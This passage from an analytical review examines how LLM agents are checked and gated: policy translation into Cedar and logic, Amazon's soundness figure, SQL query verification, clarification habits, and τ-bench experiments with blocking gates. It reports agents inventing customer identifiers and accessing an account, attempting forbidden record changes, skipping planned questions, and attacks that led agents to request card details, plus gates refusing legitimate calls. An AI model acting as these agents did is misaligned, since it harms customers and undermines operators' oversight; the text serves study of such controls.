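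AutoCedar fixes a target before anyone writes the policy. A model proposes a small formal condition for each requirement, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects it next to the source sentence. If the document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. Software then combines the approved conditions into a set *L* of requests that the policy must allow and a set *U* outside which it must allow nothing. The model writes a policy, and Cedar's tools check that the set *P* of requests it allows satisfies

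*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*.

If the check fails, the model receives a concrete request that the policy decides wrongly and tries again.

AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and every finished policy met its target. Nineteen of these policies were still wrong, all because of their targets. In 16 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies. So about one in ten finished policies passed a complete formal check without matching the written requirement. Vatsa and colleagues note that their test sentences are more explicit than real requirements documents, so a company might well see a larger share of wrong policies.

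Another test used requirements for hospital, university and conference software, and each method had to create its own vocabulary. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's vocabulary could express 253, and its policies decided 109 correctly. Most of direct generation's errors came from the hospital system, where its categories were too broad to capture distinctions the requirements depended on.

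A higher number of blocked actions is harder to interpret. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. One model writes Cedar policies from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's tools reject faulty syntax, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and other model calls judge whether the meaning is right. Other researchers had earlier coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 recorded runs in which those 23 rules had prevented every violation they covered. The new Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of those runs.

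They attribute this to broader coverage, which is probably part of the reason, but overly strict rules would have the same effect. In that group, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, only one fewer than a ban on all changes would have blocked. Some of the rules also came from the earlier tools' code rather than the written policy. The experiment had no correct translations to compare the rules with, so it measures how much they block but not how accurately they express the policy.

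### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon also sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that applies this kind of translation to what a model writes. AWS describes a policy in the service as a set of variables and logical rules that users can read in ordinary language. Byron Cook, who works on automated reasoning at Amazon, puts the service's accuracy at "up to 99%" in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026). The figure presumably comes from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper about the service by An, Bayless and colleagues.

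The service first translates a policy document into logic. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver compares the three translations. If they agree, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. An answer is "valid" if it must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either.

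An and colleagues use the example of a park to show why this can be useful. Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax is added to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The obvious calculation gives $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using it lowers her discount to 25% but still reduces the total to $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's answer, while the service returned "satisfiable" and showed the purchase that would let her visit.

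To measure reliability, An and colleagues took questions about public documents with known answers and altered some of the answers, for example by removing a condition. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved 179 answers as valid, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. They define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%.

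The advertised figure is the service's soundness, which differs from both the share of correct verdicts (42.4%) and the chance that an approved answer is right (169 of 179, or 94.4%). A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The service recognized 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%.

The measure also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. A third of the test answers were wrong, but if a company's chatbot got only 3% wrong, a checker that approved every answer would score 97%.

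An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a company running a chatbot wants to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. Answers without approval can go to a person or back to the model for revision. Their argument is reasonable for the operator, but an employee who sees the word "valid" would want to know the 94.4% figure. The service wrongly approved 10 answers, compared with 30 for three language models that judged the answers directly and had to agree, but the three models recognized about twice as many of the valid answers.

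Requiring three translations of the answer to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. But all three use the vocabulary of the same translated policy, so their agreement is not evidence that the translated policy is correct.

### Records, assertions and judgements

How much a gate can decide depends on what a rule refers to. For the retailer, a sample of rules might look like this:

| Rule as written | What decides it | What the gate can check |
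|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order may never exceed its price | Records | The ledger total against the price |
| Returns are possible for 30 days after delivery | Records, if the delivery date is among them | The number of days |
| Refunds above $200 need approval | A staff member's assertion | Whether an approval is on file |
| Sale items are non-refundable unless defective | Someone's assertion that the item is defective | Whether anyone recorded a defect |
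| Confirm the details with the customer before cancelling an order | The customer's assertion | Whether she said yes, and to what |
| Products must last a reasonable time | Judgement | Nothing until the company sets a period |
| Shipping costs are refundable in exceptional cases | Judgement | Whether a supervisor signed off |

When a rule depends on an assertion, it matters who makes it. The gate in NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. Even a real "yes" can be ambiguous. If the agent announces two changes and the customer agrees once, it's unclear whether she confirmed both. Yu and colleagues computed the violation rate under each reading for their airline agent without a gate. They found that 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy if every change needed its own confirmation,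 and 36.8% did if one "yes" covered everything announced.

Words like "reasonable" and "exceptional" don't specify a condition that software can check. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), whose system *interwhen* generates checkers from policy documents, say that instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" are particularly difficult. The retailer can replace "a reasonable time" with two years, but that creates a new rule, which excludes a machine that breaks down after 25 months whatever the circumstances. It can instead leave the judgement to a supervisor, in which case the gate checks only that the supervisor has made a decision.

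Other sentences are ambiguous although every term in them is in the database. Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon, have a method for finding the exact cases on which the readings differ. A model proposes several formulas for one sentence, and a solver sorts them from strongest to weakest. The retailer's $200 limit, which could apply to one payment or to an order's total, is a simple case. Let *R* be the amount already refunded on the order and *r* the new payment. Without approval, the strong reading allows the payment only if *R* + *r* ≤ 200. The weak reading requires only *r* ≤ 200. They disagree exactly when

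*r* ≤ 200 and *R* + *r* > 200,

for instance when the agent wants to pay $110 after an earlier $150. The company can settle that case without reading any logic, and until it does, the gate can safely enforce the strong reading.

For harder sentences, a language model must judge whether each step from a stronger formula to a weaker one allows only additional cases that still comply with the rule. The proof that the chosen formula is safe assumes that the model never wrongly accepts such a step. In 20 cloud-security cases that experts judged, the method always chose a safe formula, while choosing the most common candidate formula was unsafe in five. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further statements, but they inspected only the choices that another model had flagged, so there may have been more.

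*FOL-Proof* (2026) works from the grammar of the sentence and certifies that a formula is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of it. If the rule is ambiguous, the retailer would still have to check whether this is the reading it intended.

### Review by people and test cases

Before a company enforces the translated rules, its staff can read them in their formal version and try them on examples. There is some evidence that this helps.

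An and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy into rules a machine can check and had people revise the result. They then compared both versions on 62 test statements, about a third of which weren't used in the revision. The unrevised version wrongly approved two statements and recognized 11 of the 44 valid ones. The revised version wrongly approved none and recognized 20. The work took several person-hours. It revealed that a general rule denying refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated contradicted an exception for people denied boarding. It also revealed that the policy left unclear whether a passenger who took a flight that left five hours late could get a refund. With only one policy and a difference of two wrong approvals, the study shows that review can find errors but gives little evidence of how many it misses.

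Reading formal rules without help may not be enough. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which participants reviewed changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% with a tool that gave them a precise, readable description of the requests a policy allows. For AutoCedar, 14 participants preferred its policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 comparisons, but Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested how well people do as its reviewers.

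People can also make the same mistake as the model. Under the airline policy in τ²-bench, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but the cabin can be changed if the flights stay the same. Both the rule that NOMOS compiled and the corresponding hand-written rule blocked those cabin changes, so comparing the two did not reveal the error. Yu and colleagues found it by having another model review individual refusals and checking its objections against the transcripts. That reviewer also made mistakes: in a related audit it disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77 calls, and the transcripts proved it wrong on 30 of them.

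*interwhen* (Bhat et al.) makes review easier by reducing what people have to read. A model writes a formal specification in Lean, then the code for each checker, then a proof that the code matches the specification. Lean checks the proof, so people need to review only the specification. This rules out programming errors in the checkers, but if the model misunderstood a rule, the specification would be wrong and the code would implement the same mistake.

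Amazon's service can also use a solver to generate test cases from the translated rules. For the retailer, one case might read, "A customer bought a kettle in a sale. No defect is on record. The rules do not allow a refund." A member of staff can say whether that is right without reading any logic, and might add that customers usually report leaks by phone and nobody records them. But the solver can vary only what the translated policy has a variable for, so if the translator left out defects, no generated case will mention one.

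## Checking single answers drawn from company data

Agents also answer questions about a company's records, and a wrong answer can lead to a bad decision even if the agent breaks no rule. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks, "How many refunds did we make in March?" The agent answers in four steps.

1. It chooses a reading of the question, for example that "in March" refers to the day the money went out.
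2. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
SELECT * FROM refunds
WHERE paid_on BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

3. The database runs the query, and a tool returns the rows to the model.
4. The model turns the rows into a sentence, such as "We made 343 refunds in March."

Mature database software rarely makes mistakes in the third step. Other software can check much of the fourth, if the database returns enough information about the result. The first two steps, which researchers call text-to-SQL, are harder to check because the question is in ordinary language.

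### Queries that run but answer another question

In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) had an agent write queries for 236 requests about finance, human resources and road accidents. Every query ran without error, but the researchers read each one and judged that 153 (65%) computed something other than what was requested.

When asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, the agent ranked them by number of deaths, which favours busy intersections. It treated any account with a negative balance as one with recurring overdrafts. To find the total repaid on a loan, it added the payments to the amount borrowed, which counted the principal twice. The most common problem (28% of the failures) was choosing an arbitrary cutoff for a comparative word, such as $10,000 for "unusually large" withdrawals.

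The agent used GPT-4o, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The count also depends on judgement. Mahmud and Kandogan would call a withdrawal unusually large if it is more than two standard deviations above the average, but that is a convention too. Some of the 153 queries may be better described as undisclosed choices than as mistakes. That distinction doesn't help the person who asked, because she sees only the result.

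### What follows from the rows that came back

A check can give a definite verdict only on the last step, where the agent turns rows into a sentence. Zhang borrows the idea of a "certain answer" from database theory. In his example, the tool delivers 100 of 343 rows and also reports the total. The same numbers fit the manager's question about refunds.

Let *R* be the 100 delivered rows and *S* the full result. The checker doesn't have *S*, but *S* must contain *R* and have 343 rows. The results consistent with the report are therefore

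Rep = { *S* : *R* ⊆ *S* and |*S*| = 343 }.

A claim counts as certified only if it is true for every *S* in this set. The check therefore certifies "We made 343 refunds", which is true for every *S*, and refutes "We made 100 refunds", which is false for every *S*. It can neither certify nor refute "We refunded no grinders", even if the 100 rows contain no grinder, because one of the other 243 might.

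Suppose 12 of the delivered refunds were for coffee machines. Among the 243 missing rows there could be none or 243 more, so the true count *c* satisfies

12 ≤ *c* ≤ 12 + (343 − 100) = 255.

The result doesn't support an agent's statement that "12 refunds were for coffee machines", but "at least 12" would pass. If the tool hadn't reported a total, there would be no known upper limit on the number of coffee machine refunds.

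Sums work similarly if the company can guarantee a limit on each value. Suppose the query covers only refunds without staff approval, which the gate limits to $200 each. If the delivered refunds add up to $6,200, the full sum lies between $6,200 and $6,200 + 243 × $200 = $54,800. The largest refund overall is at least as large as the largest on the page, but may be larger. A list of the ten largest refunds is certain to be correct only if the tool sorted the rows by amount before cutting them off.

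In a longer task, an agent can easily lose track of the missing rows. It might save the 100 rows in a temporary table and count them three steps later. That query reads the whole temporary table, so the count of 100 would be marked complete in its report. Zhang therefore attaches the conditions of a result to everything computed from it. A filtered list is complete only if the original list was, and a list that combines two others is complete only if both were.

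### What the database has to report

For this check, each result needs a descriptor, a record of the conditions under which it holds:

- whether the rows are complete or a limit cut them off
- the exact total, or at least a lower limit
- the order of the rows
- any approximation error
- which data the result came from
- which snapshot of the database the query read, and which period it covers

Database software already has most of this information when it runs a query, even if the agent wrote the SQL freely. The snapshot matters because a correction entered in April can change the number of March refunds. A saved answer of "343" may then be wrong, but "343 in the records as of March 31" is still true.

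Many tools report much less. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a lookup that returns only the first matching record. If a customer asks about "my order", the agent can't tell whether she has others, so a careful agent has to ask every time, even when she has only one. If the tool also returned the number of matches, the agent could act when there is one and ask when there are more.

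The descriptor is a trusted component, so the check is reliable only if the descriptor is accurate. The search service in *SilentProbe* dropped a filter and reported success. It could also have attached an exact total to the wrong search, and the check would have certified the result.

Recording these conditions takes little work, but Zhang notes that establishing them can take as much work as the query itself. The database may have to read far beyond the first page to give an exact total. Running the query again later is often no substitute, since the data may have changed or the outside service may not allow it.

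A check can also leave users with fewer answers. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes an agent in the database tool LibreDB Studio. Every claim in the agent's reports must cite a completed read or a recorded description of the database's structure, and software rejects citations that don't match the run's log. The paper calls this rule a substantial source of lost answers. The tests used small models, and stronger ones might cite more reliably. The rule is also weaker than Zhang's check, because a claim can cite a real result that doesn't support it.

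Zhang's check needs claims in a form that software can compare with the result. He suggests that software fill in the numbers and names in a report from checked claims and mark all other text as uncertified. The software could certify the number in "We made 343 refunds in March because of a faulty batch of coffee machines", but not the cause.

### Comparing the query with a reference

All of this assumes that the query was right. Researchers test queries with benchmarks such as BIRD, which pairs each question with a reference query written by a person. The usual grader runs the generated query and the reference on one test database and compares the rows they return, but two different queries can return the same rows there by chance.

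Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, instead search for a database on which the two queries differ. They limit the search to databases with at most *K* rows in each table. Two queries *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are equivalent up to *K* if

*Q*₁(*D*) = *Q*₂(*D*) for every database *D* with at most *K* rows per table.

An SMT solver looks for a counterexample. If one query selects refunds above $100 and the other selects refunds of $100 or more, they return different results on a table with a single refund of exactly $100, so *K* = 1 is enough. A test database without a $100 refund would not reveal the difference.

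Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions, with up to five rows per table. Their measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The system that ranked first on the ordinary test fell from 71.3% to 58.8% and came third. A query still counted as correct if the solver ran out of time or couldn't handle the SQL, so a complete check might find more differences. In a sample of 50 differences, the generated query was the main problem in only 26% of cases, and more often the reference query was wrong.

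Some counterexamples also contain data that no real company would have. To avoid these, *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) extracts constraints from example data, such as the permitted values of a column, and has a language model discard or relax those that look accidental. With the remaining constraints, accuracy was still 6 to 9 points lower than on the ordinary test. The solver found a counterexample in less than a second on average.

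A search that finds no counterexample proves only that the queries agree on small databases. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) gives the example of two queries for the names of VIP customers. One lists each name once, and the other lists it once per customer. They agree on every database with one customer and differ as soon as two VIP customers share a name. Other differences appear only in much larger databases. In one set of tests, a fifth of the query pairs that an earlier tool had reported as "checked" were not equivalent, and two of those pairs needed counterexamples with more than a thousand rows.

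For some simple queries, the same paper proves how far the search has to go. If two queries only join tables and test for equal values, and they are not equivalent, they already disagree on a database with at most

2^*w* · |*Q*|

rows. Here |*Q*| is the number of tables the query reads, counting repeats, and *w* is the number of columns it reads in which different values add further copies to the answer, as different customer numbers do in the second VIP query. With three tables and one such column the limit is six rows, and a search up to six that finds nothing is a full proof. No such limit can exist for SQL as a whole, because equivalence is undecidable: as An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, point out, a single counterexample disproves it, but no general method can always prove it.

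Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. In one case, the bounded checker in *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time from 802 milliseconds to 11. It also handled all 997 query pairs tested, while the best earlier tool supported 716.

### Live questions have no reference

Nobody has written a reference query for the manager's question. If the retailer had one, it would run that query instead of asking an agent. But when an agent rewrites an existing query to make it faster, the original serves as the reference. Such rewrites are worth checking because they often change the results. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which about a third of more than 3,100 rewrites by language models returned different results from the original.

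When there is no reference to check a query against, *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) compares two queries for the same question. A language model writes both, ideally optimizing one for speed and the other for readability, and software tries to prove in Lean that they give the same answer on every database, whatever its size. If the proof attempt fails, the software searches for a counterexample, a database on which the answers differ. Finding one shows that at least one query is wrong. The company can also supply facts about its data, such as that the total on each line is the quantity times the price, and the proof lists the facts it depends on.

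The method ignores duplicate rows, so it would treat a query that lists the refund amounts on an order as equivalent to one that lists them without repeated values. For the two $150 refunds on the coffee machine, the first query returns two rows and the second returns one.

Gadgil and colleagues consider agreement strong evidence, because two wrong translations would agree only if they were wrong in exactly the same way. This reasoning is good for slips in the SQL but weaker for misreadings, since one model may well misread the question the same way twice. If both queries count refunds by payment date and the manager meant order date, the proof will succeed even though the answer is wrong.

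### Why the database can't reveal what the question meant

Two managers might ask the same question about March refunds. The finance manager wants the payments that went out in March, while the logistics manager wants the March orders that were later refunded. If a query answers only one of these requests, a check that uses only the question, the query and the data will give both managers the same verdict, so it will be wrong for one of them. More data or a better solver doesn't change this, because the missing information is what each manager wanted. That has to come from the manager herself or from something the company knows about her.

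In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent obtains that information. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately incomplete requests, access to the database, and a simulated user who could answer questions. The 171 requests came from a version of BIRD and had an average of 3.6 points that needed clarification. The agent's query returned the correct result in 74.3% of cases, but the agent both asked about every open point and got the correct result in only 33.9%. In the other 40.4%, the result was also correct, but the agent had guessed at least one point. Those guesses would be wrong for a user who meant something else.

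When the agent received all the information from the database at the start, it asked fewer questions and its accuracy fell to 69.6%. In another variant, the agent independently wrote a second query and resumed asking questions when the two queries disagreed, which resembles the double translation in *SeQLean*. Accuracy was 74.9%, almost the same as before, and the share of correct results with every point clarified was 31.6%. This fits the suspicion that two attempts by one model often share an assumption, though Li and colleagues didn't compare the queries with a formal proof.

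Agents also skip questions they have planned. When told to plan its questions first, the agent planned 4.1 on average but asked 3.3. After a few answers, it became confident and wrote the query without asking the rest.

A related problem is that models sometimes write a query for a question the database can't answer. In *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark with nine models, conversations still ended with a query 51% of the time when the model asked for clarification and the simulated user refused. When models had to respond to the same questions immediately, they wrote a query only 24% of the time.

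### Asking, and writing definitions down

Forcing the agent to ask more questions raises its accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, the agent reached 64.9% accuracy with two questions per request and 88.9% with ten. But few managers would accept ten questions before every report. Only about half of the ten concerned a point that mattered, and the user couldn't answer some of the others.

Li and colleagues' system, PlanPool, therefore keeps the planned questions in a list that software manages, outside the model's text. The agent can't submit a query until it has asked or deliberately removed each question. On the same 171 requests, the agent using PlanPool asked 4.2 questions on average, compared with 2.3 for the unassisted agent. The share of results that were correct and had every point clarified rose from 33.9% to 49.1%, and accuracy rose to 81.3%.

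On a second set of 225 requests, accuracy stayed at 67.1%, while the share of requests that were both fully clarified and answered correctly rose from 31.6% to 48.0%. A company that measured only accuracy would have seen no benefit. The software guarantees that no planned question is dropped unnoticed, but the model still determines which questions are on the list. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had every clarification, so its accuracy on ordinary requests could be lower.

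Zhang suggests another way to limit the number of questions. The agent runs the query under each plausible reading and asks the manager only if the results differ materially. For example, if 343 refunds went out in March and 343 March orders were later refunded, the agent can answer and note which reading it used. If the second number is 290, it should ask. This saves the manager's time, but it works only if the model generates the second reading.

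A company can set the meaning of recurring terms in advance with a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping from business terms and measures to database tables and columns. It might specify that "revenue" means online sales excluding cancelled orders, or that "inventory" means the latest daily count rather than a sum over days.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested a simpler version, a four-kilobyte text with such definitions. Three models answered 100 questions about a retail database in one attempt each. They got between 45.5% and 50.5% right without the text and between 67.7% and 68.7% right with it, so almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and they used only one dataset.

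A definition written in the prompt relies on the model to apply it. In the other version, the model picks a defined measure and ordinary software writes the SQL, so "revenue" is always calculated the same way. A request for an undefined measure then returns an error instead of a plausible number. *GROUND* (2026), which also enforces definitions in software, found that some properties no longer varied between models or runs, but recognizing that a measure was undefined and deciding to ask still depended on the model. The retailer can guarantee how "revenue" is calculated, but it can only estimate how often the agent notices that a manager meant something else.

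### Reporting three numbers

The choice of what to do with unchecked answers affects how reliable an agent looks. Suppose three agents receive the same 1,000 questions and use the same check, which can certify that 700 of the answers follow from their query results. The first agent releases all 1,000 answers as facts. The second releases only the 700. The third releases everything but marks the remaining 300 as unchecked. Zhang's three numbers for this claim would be:

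| Agent | Coverage (share of questions answered) | Certified rate (share of answers with valid backing) | Unsupported rate (share of answers presented as backed without it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything as fact | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Withholds unchecked answers | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Marks unchecked answers | 100% | 70% | 0% |

The first and third agents have the same coverage, although the first presents 300 unchecked answers as facts. They also have the same certified rate, and the second agent, which leaves 300 questions unanswered, scores better on that measure. The second and third have the same unsupported rate. A company needs all three numbers to see what each agent does, and the choice between the second and the third depends on whether its staff pay attention to the mark.

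All three agents could have misread every question and still have produced the same figures in this table. Zhang reports the share of correct answers separately, because measuring it requires correct answers from a source outside the system.

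## Experiments with checks that block an agent's actions

If the gate blocks a second $150 refund on the $260 coffee machine, the agent might offer the customer the remaining $110, pass the case to a supervisor, or keep requesting $150 until it runs out of steps. Rule 3 holds in all three cases, so the proof about the gate doesn't show which will happen, even though the outcomes differ for the customer. Only experiments can show how blocking single actions affects the whole task, and the results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict.

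To compare them, it helps to split the success rate into safe successes and unsafe ones, in which the agent reaches the goal but breaks a rule.

A block can turn an unsafe success into a failure, which lowers the success rate and leaves the safe success rate unchanged. If the agent then completes the task in a permitted way, the safe success rate rises. A block can also allow a run to succeed by stopping a wrong change to the records that would have made it fail.

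### A model as the verifier

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 simulated conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the first of three set-ups, the model's tool calls took effect immediately. In the second, the model made a plan, proposed an action and then judged the proposal under a separate verifier prompt. The third added the company's policy rules to that prompt. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and tried again, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went through anyway.

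The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings, and the runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this extra cost the verifier tax. It looks like a strong case against blocking until one compares the third set-up with the plain one:

| Agent and domain | Success, plain | Success, with verifier | Safe success, plain | Safe success, with verifier |
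|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier didn't lower it in any of the four settings. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless summarize the finding in their survey as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). They give the claim their lowest certainty grade because it rests on one study of one benchmark, with no confidence interval for the 94% and 5% figures.

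The details of the experiment suggest that agents make up identifiers even when nothing blocks them, a simpler explanation for their unsafe actions than the survey's, which is that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. An audit found invented or otherwise ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 and, according to the researchers, gained access to an account. This happened in the plain set-up, which had no verifier. The verifier would have been unlikely to stop the lookup, because its prompt tells it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Sah and colleagues propose a gate in ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't retrieved earlier in the run.

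The paper describes the 94% figure in two ways. In one place it is the share of forbidden proposals that the verifier stopped, which was 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Elsewhere it is a share of runs. Only the first description fits the data, because the verifier intervened 1,030 times across the 1,980 runs that used it, and in no more than 71% of the runs in any single setting. Even the share of proposals presumably excludes invented identifiers, which otherwise could not have appeared in nearly every retail run.

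Recovery after a block was low, from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero in retail. But the retail figure for that model is based on only three safety rejections, and the same paper gives a recovery rate of 17% for policy rejections. Low recovery also partly reflects how rarely the models succeeded at all, since runs without any rejection or tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs whose only problem was a rejection.

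Letting the third rejected proposal through has a limited effect on the results. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and counting them all as failures would change one result. Both set-ups with a verifier also had the extra planning step, so the verifier accounts for only part of the added token use.

### Gates in ordinary code

Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools in their simulated airline, the source of the 78% figure for silent failures. One blocks cancellations that aren't allowed because of the fare, the booking time, the insurance or a segment already flown. Another checks baggage charges, a third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read. Each gate reads the database and doesn't call a model. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result.

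With GPT-4o mini, success on the 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The researchers then ran every task 15 more times with new random seeds and saw almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to sampling luck. The rerun doesn't show that the gates would help on new tasks, because it used the same 50.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rising from 8% without gates to 26% with them.

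In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. A model may accept the false information, but the gate checks the booking itself. In tests with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and they didn't repeat this part, so the true effect could be very small. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

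### Gates that refuse the wrong calls

A gate written in ordinary code applies its rule consistently even when the rule is wrong, so it can block calls that the agent should make. A gate's precision is the share of its refusals that were right. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the refused call. By this standard, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, and the gate for unread records was right in 70 of 90. The baggage gate was right in 2 of 42 (5%), so it blocked 40 changes that the agent should have made.

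They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. Its precision makes that plausible, but their other evidence is weaker. When they removed this gate from a set of five, success fell by only 2 points, far less than the total gain. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger gate, which had been right all nine times. Random variation probably explains much of these differences.

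A gate can also look safe because it refuses most of the work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate whose decision procedure had been proved correct in Lean. On a benchmark of attacks, the gate let agents read a customer's own records but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of runs instead of 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of those tasks required a change. In telecom, where few tasks required one, success on legitimate tasks stayed at 75%.

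The attacks that still worked did harm through what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details under a false pretext. None of them changed the records. The gate checks only tool calls, so it could not block these messages.

### Why airline tasks gained more than retail tasks

Several groups have tested gates on both kinds of task. Yu and colleagues tested the gates that NOMOS compiled from the written policies, and Sankar and colleagues tested theirs with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. The table gives success rates without and with the gate, counting successes even when the agent broke a rule along the way.

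| Experiment | Agent | Check | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Same model, with policy | 22.7% → 23.3% | 21.2% → 21.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Four handwritten gates | 29.6% → 42.0% | Eight tasks only |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26B | Compiled gate | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | Proved gate that gives reasons | 68.8% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 66.0% |

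The rows can't be compared with each other because the agents, simulated customers and benchmark versions differ. Within rows, agents with gates in ordinary code succeeded more often on airline tasks and less often on retail tasks, though several of the differences could be noise. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports another airline experiment that fits this pattern. Its gate raised success by 15 points and cut the share of runs with a wrongful change by 19 points, and both confidence intervals exclude zero.

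One likely reason is that the airline's tools carry out many changes that the policy forbids, while the retail tools already check much of the policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 32 such checks in the retail tools, but points out that the airline's policy is also more complex, so comparing two domains can't separate the two causes. On the eight retail tasks that Reddy and colleagues tried, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which is within the noise. They trace most of the drop to a bug that made their gate refuse corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

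Sankar and colleagues may have caused some of their retail losses in a similar way. One of their retail rules was stricter than the benchmark's policy and accounts for 158 refusals.

Another reason is that the right outcome of many airline tasks is to change nothing. Yu and colleagues repeated their airline test with Llama-3.3-70B, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the gate. In the 250 runs with the gate, the agent made 28 changes and succeeded 117 times, so at least 89 successes, about three quarters, involved no change. An agent that wrongly cancels bookings improves a lot on such tasks once a gate stops it. The retailer would gain less from this effect if most of its customers are owed a refund.

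The experiments also define success differently. Reddy and colleagues report whether the database was correct at the end. An agent that reads an account before verifying the customer could still count as successful, so their 42.0% success rate may include unsafe runs. Sah and colleagues check the whole run for violations, and by that stricter standard their agents almost never succeeded.

Yu and colleagues report both measures. In retail, 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate broke a rule, compared with 11 of 229 with it. Overall success fell slightly, but safe success rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. The size of that gain depends on how the policy's ambiguous "yes" is interpreted. If one confirmation covers every change the agent has announced, safe success without the gate was 47.1%, and the improvement nearly disappears. On airline tasks, safe success rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, and the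 gain is clear under either interpretation.

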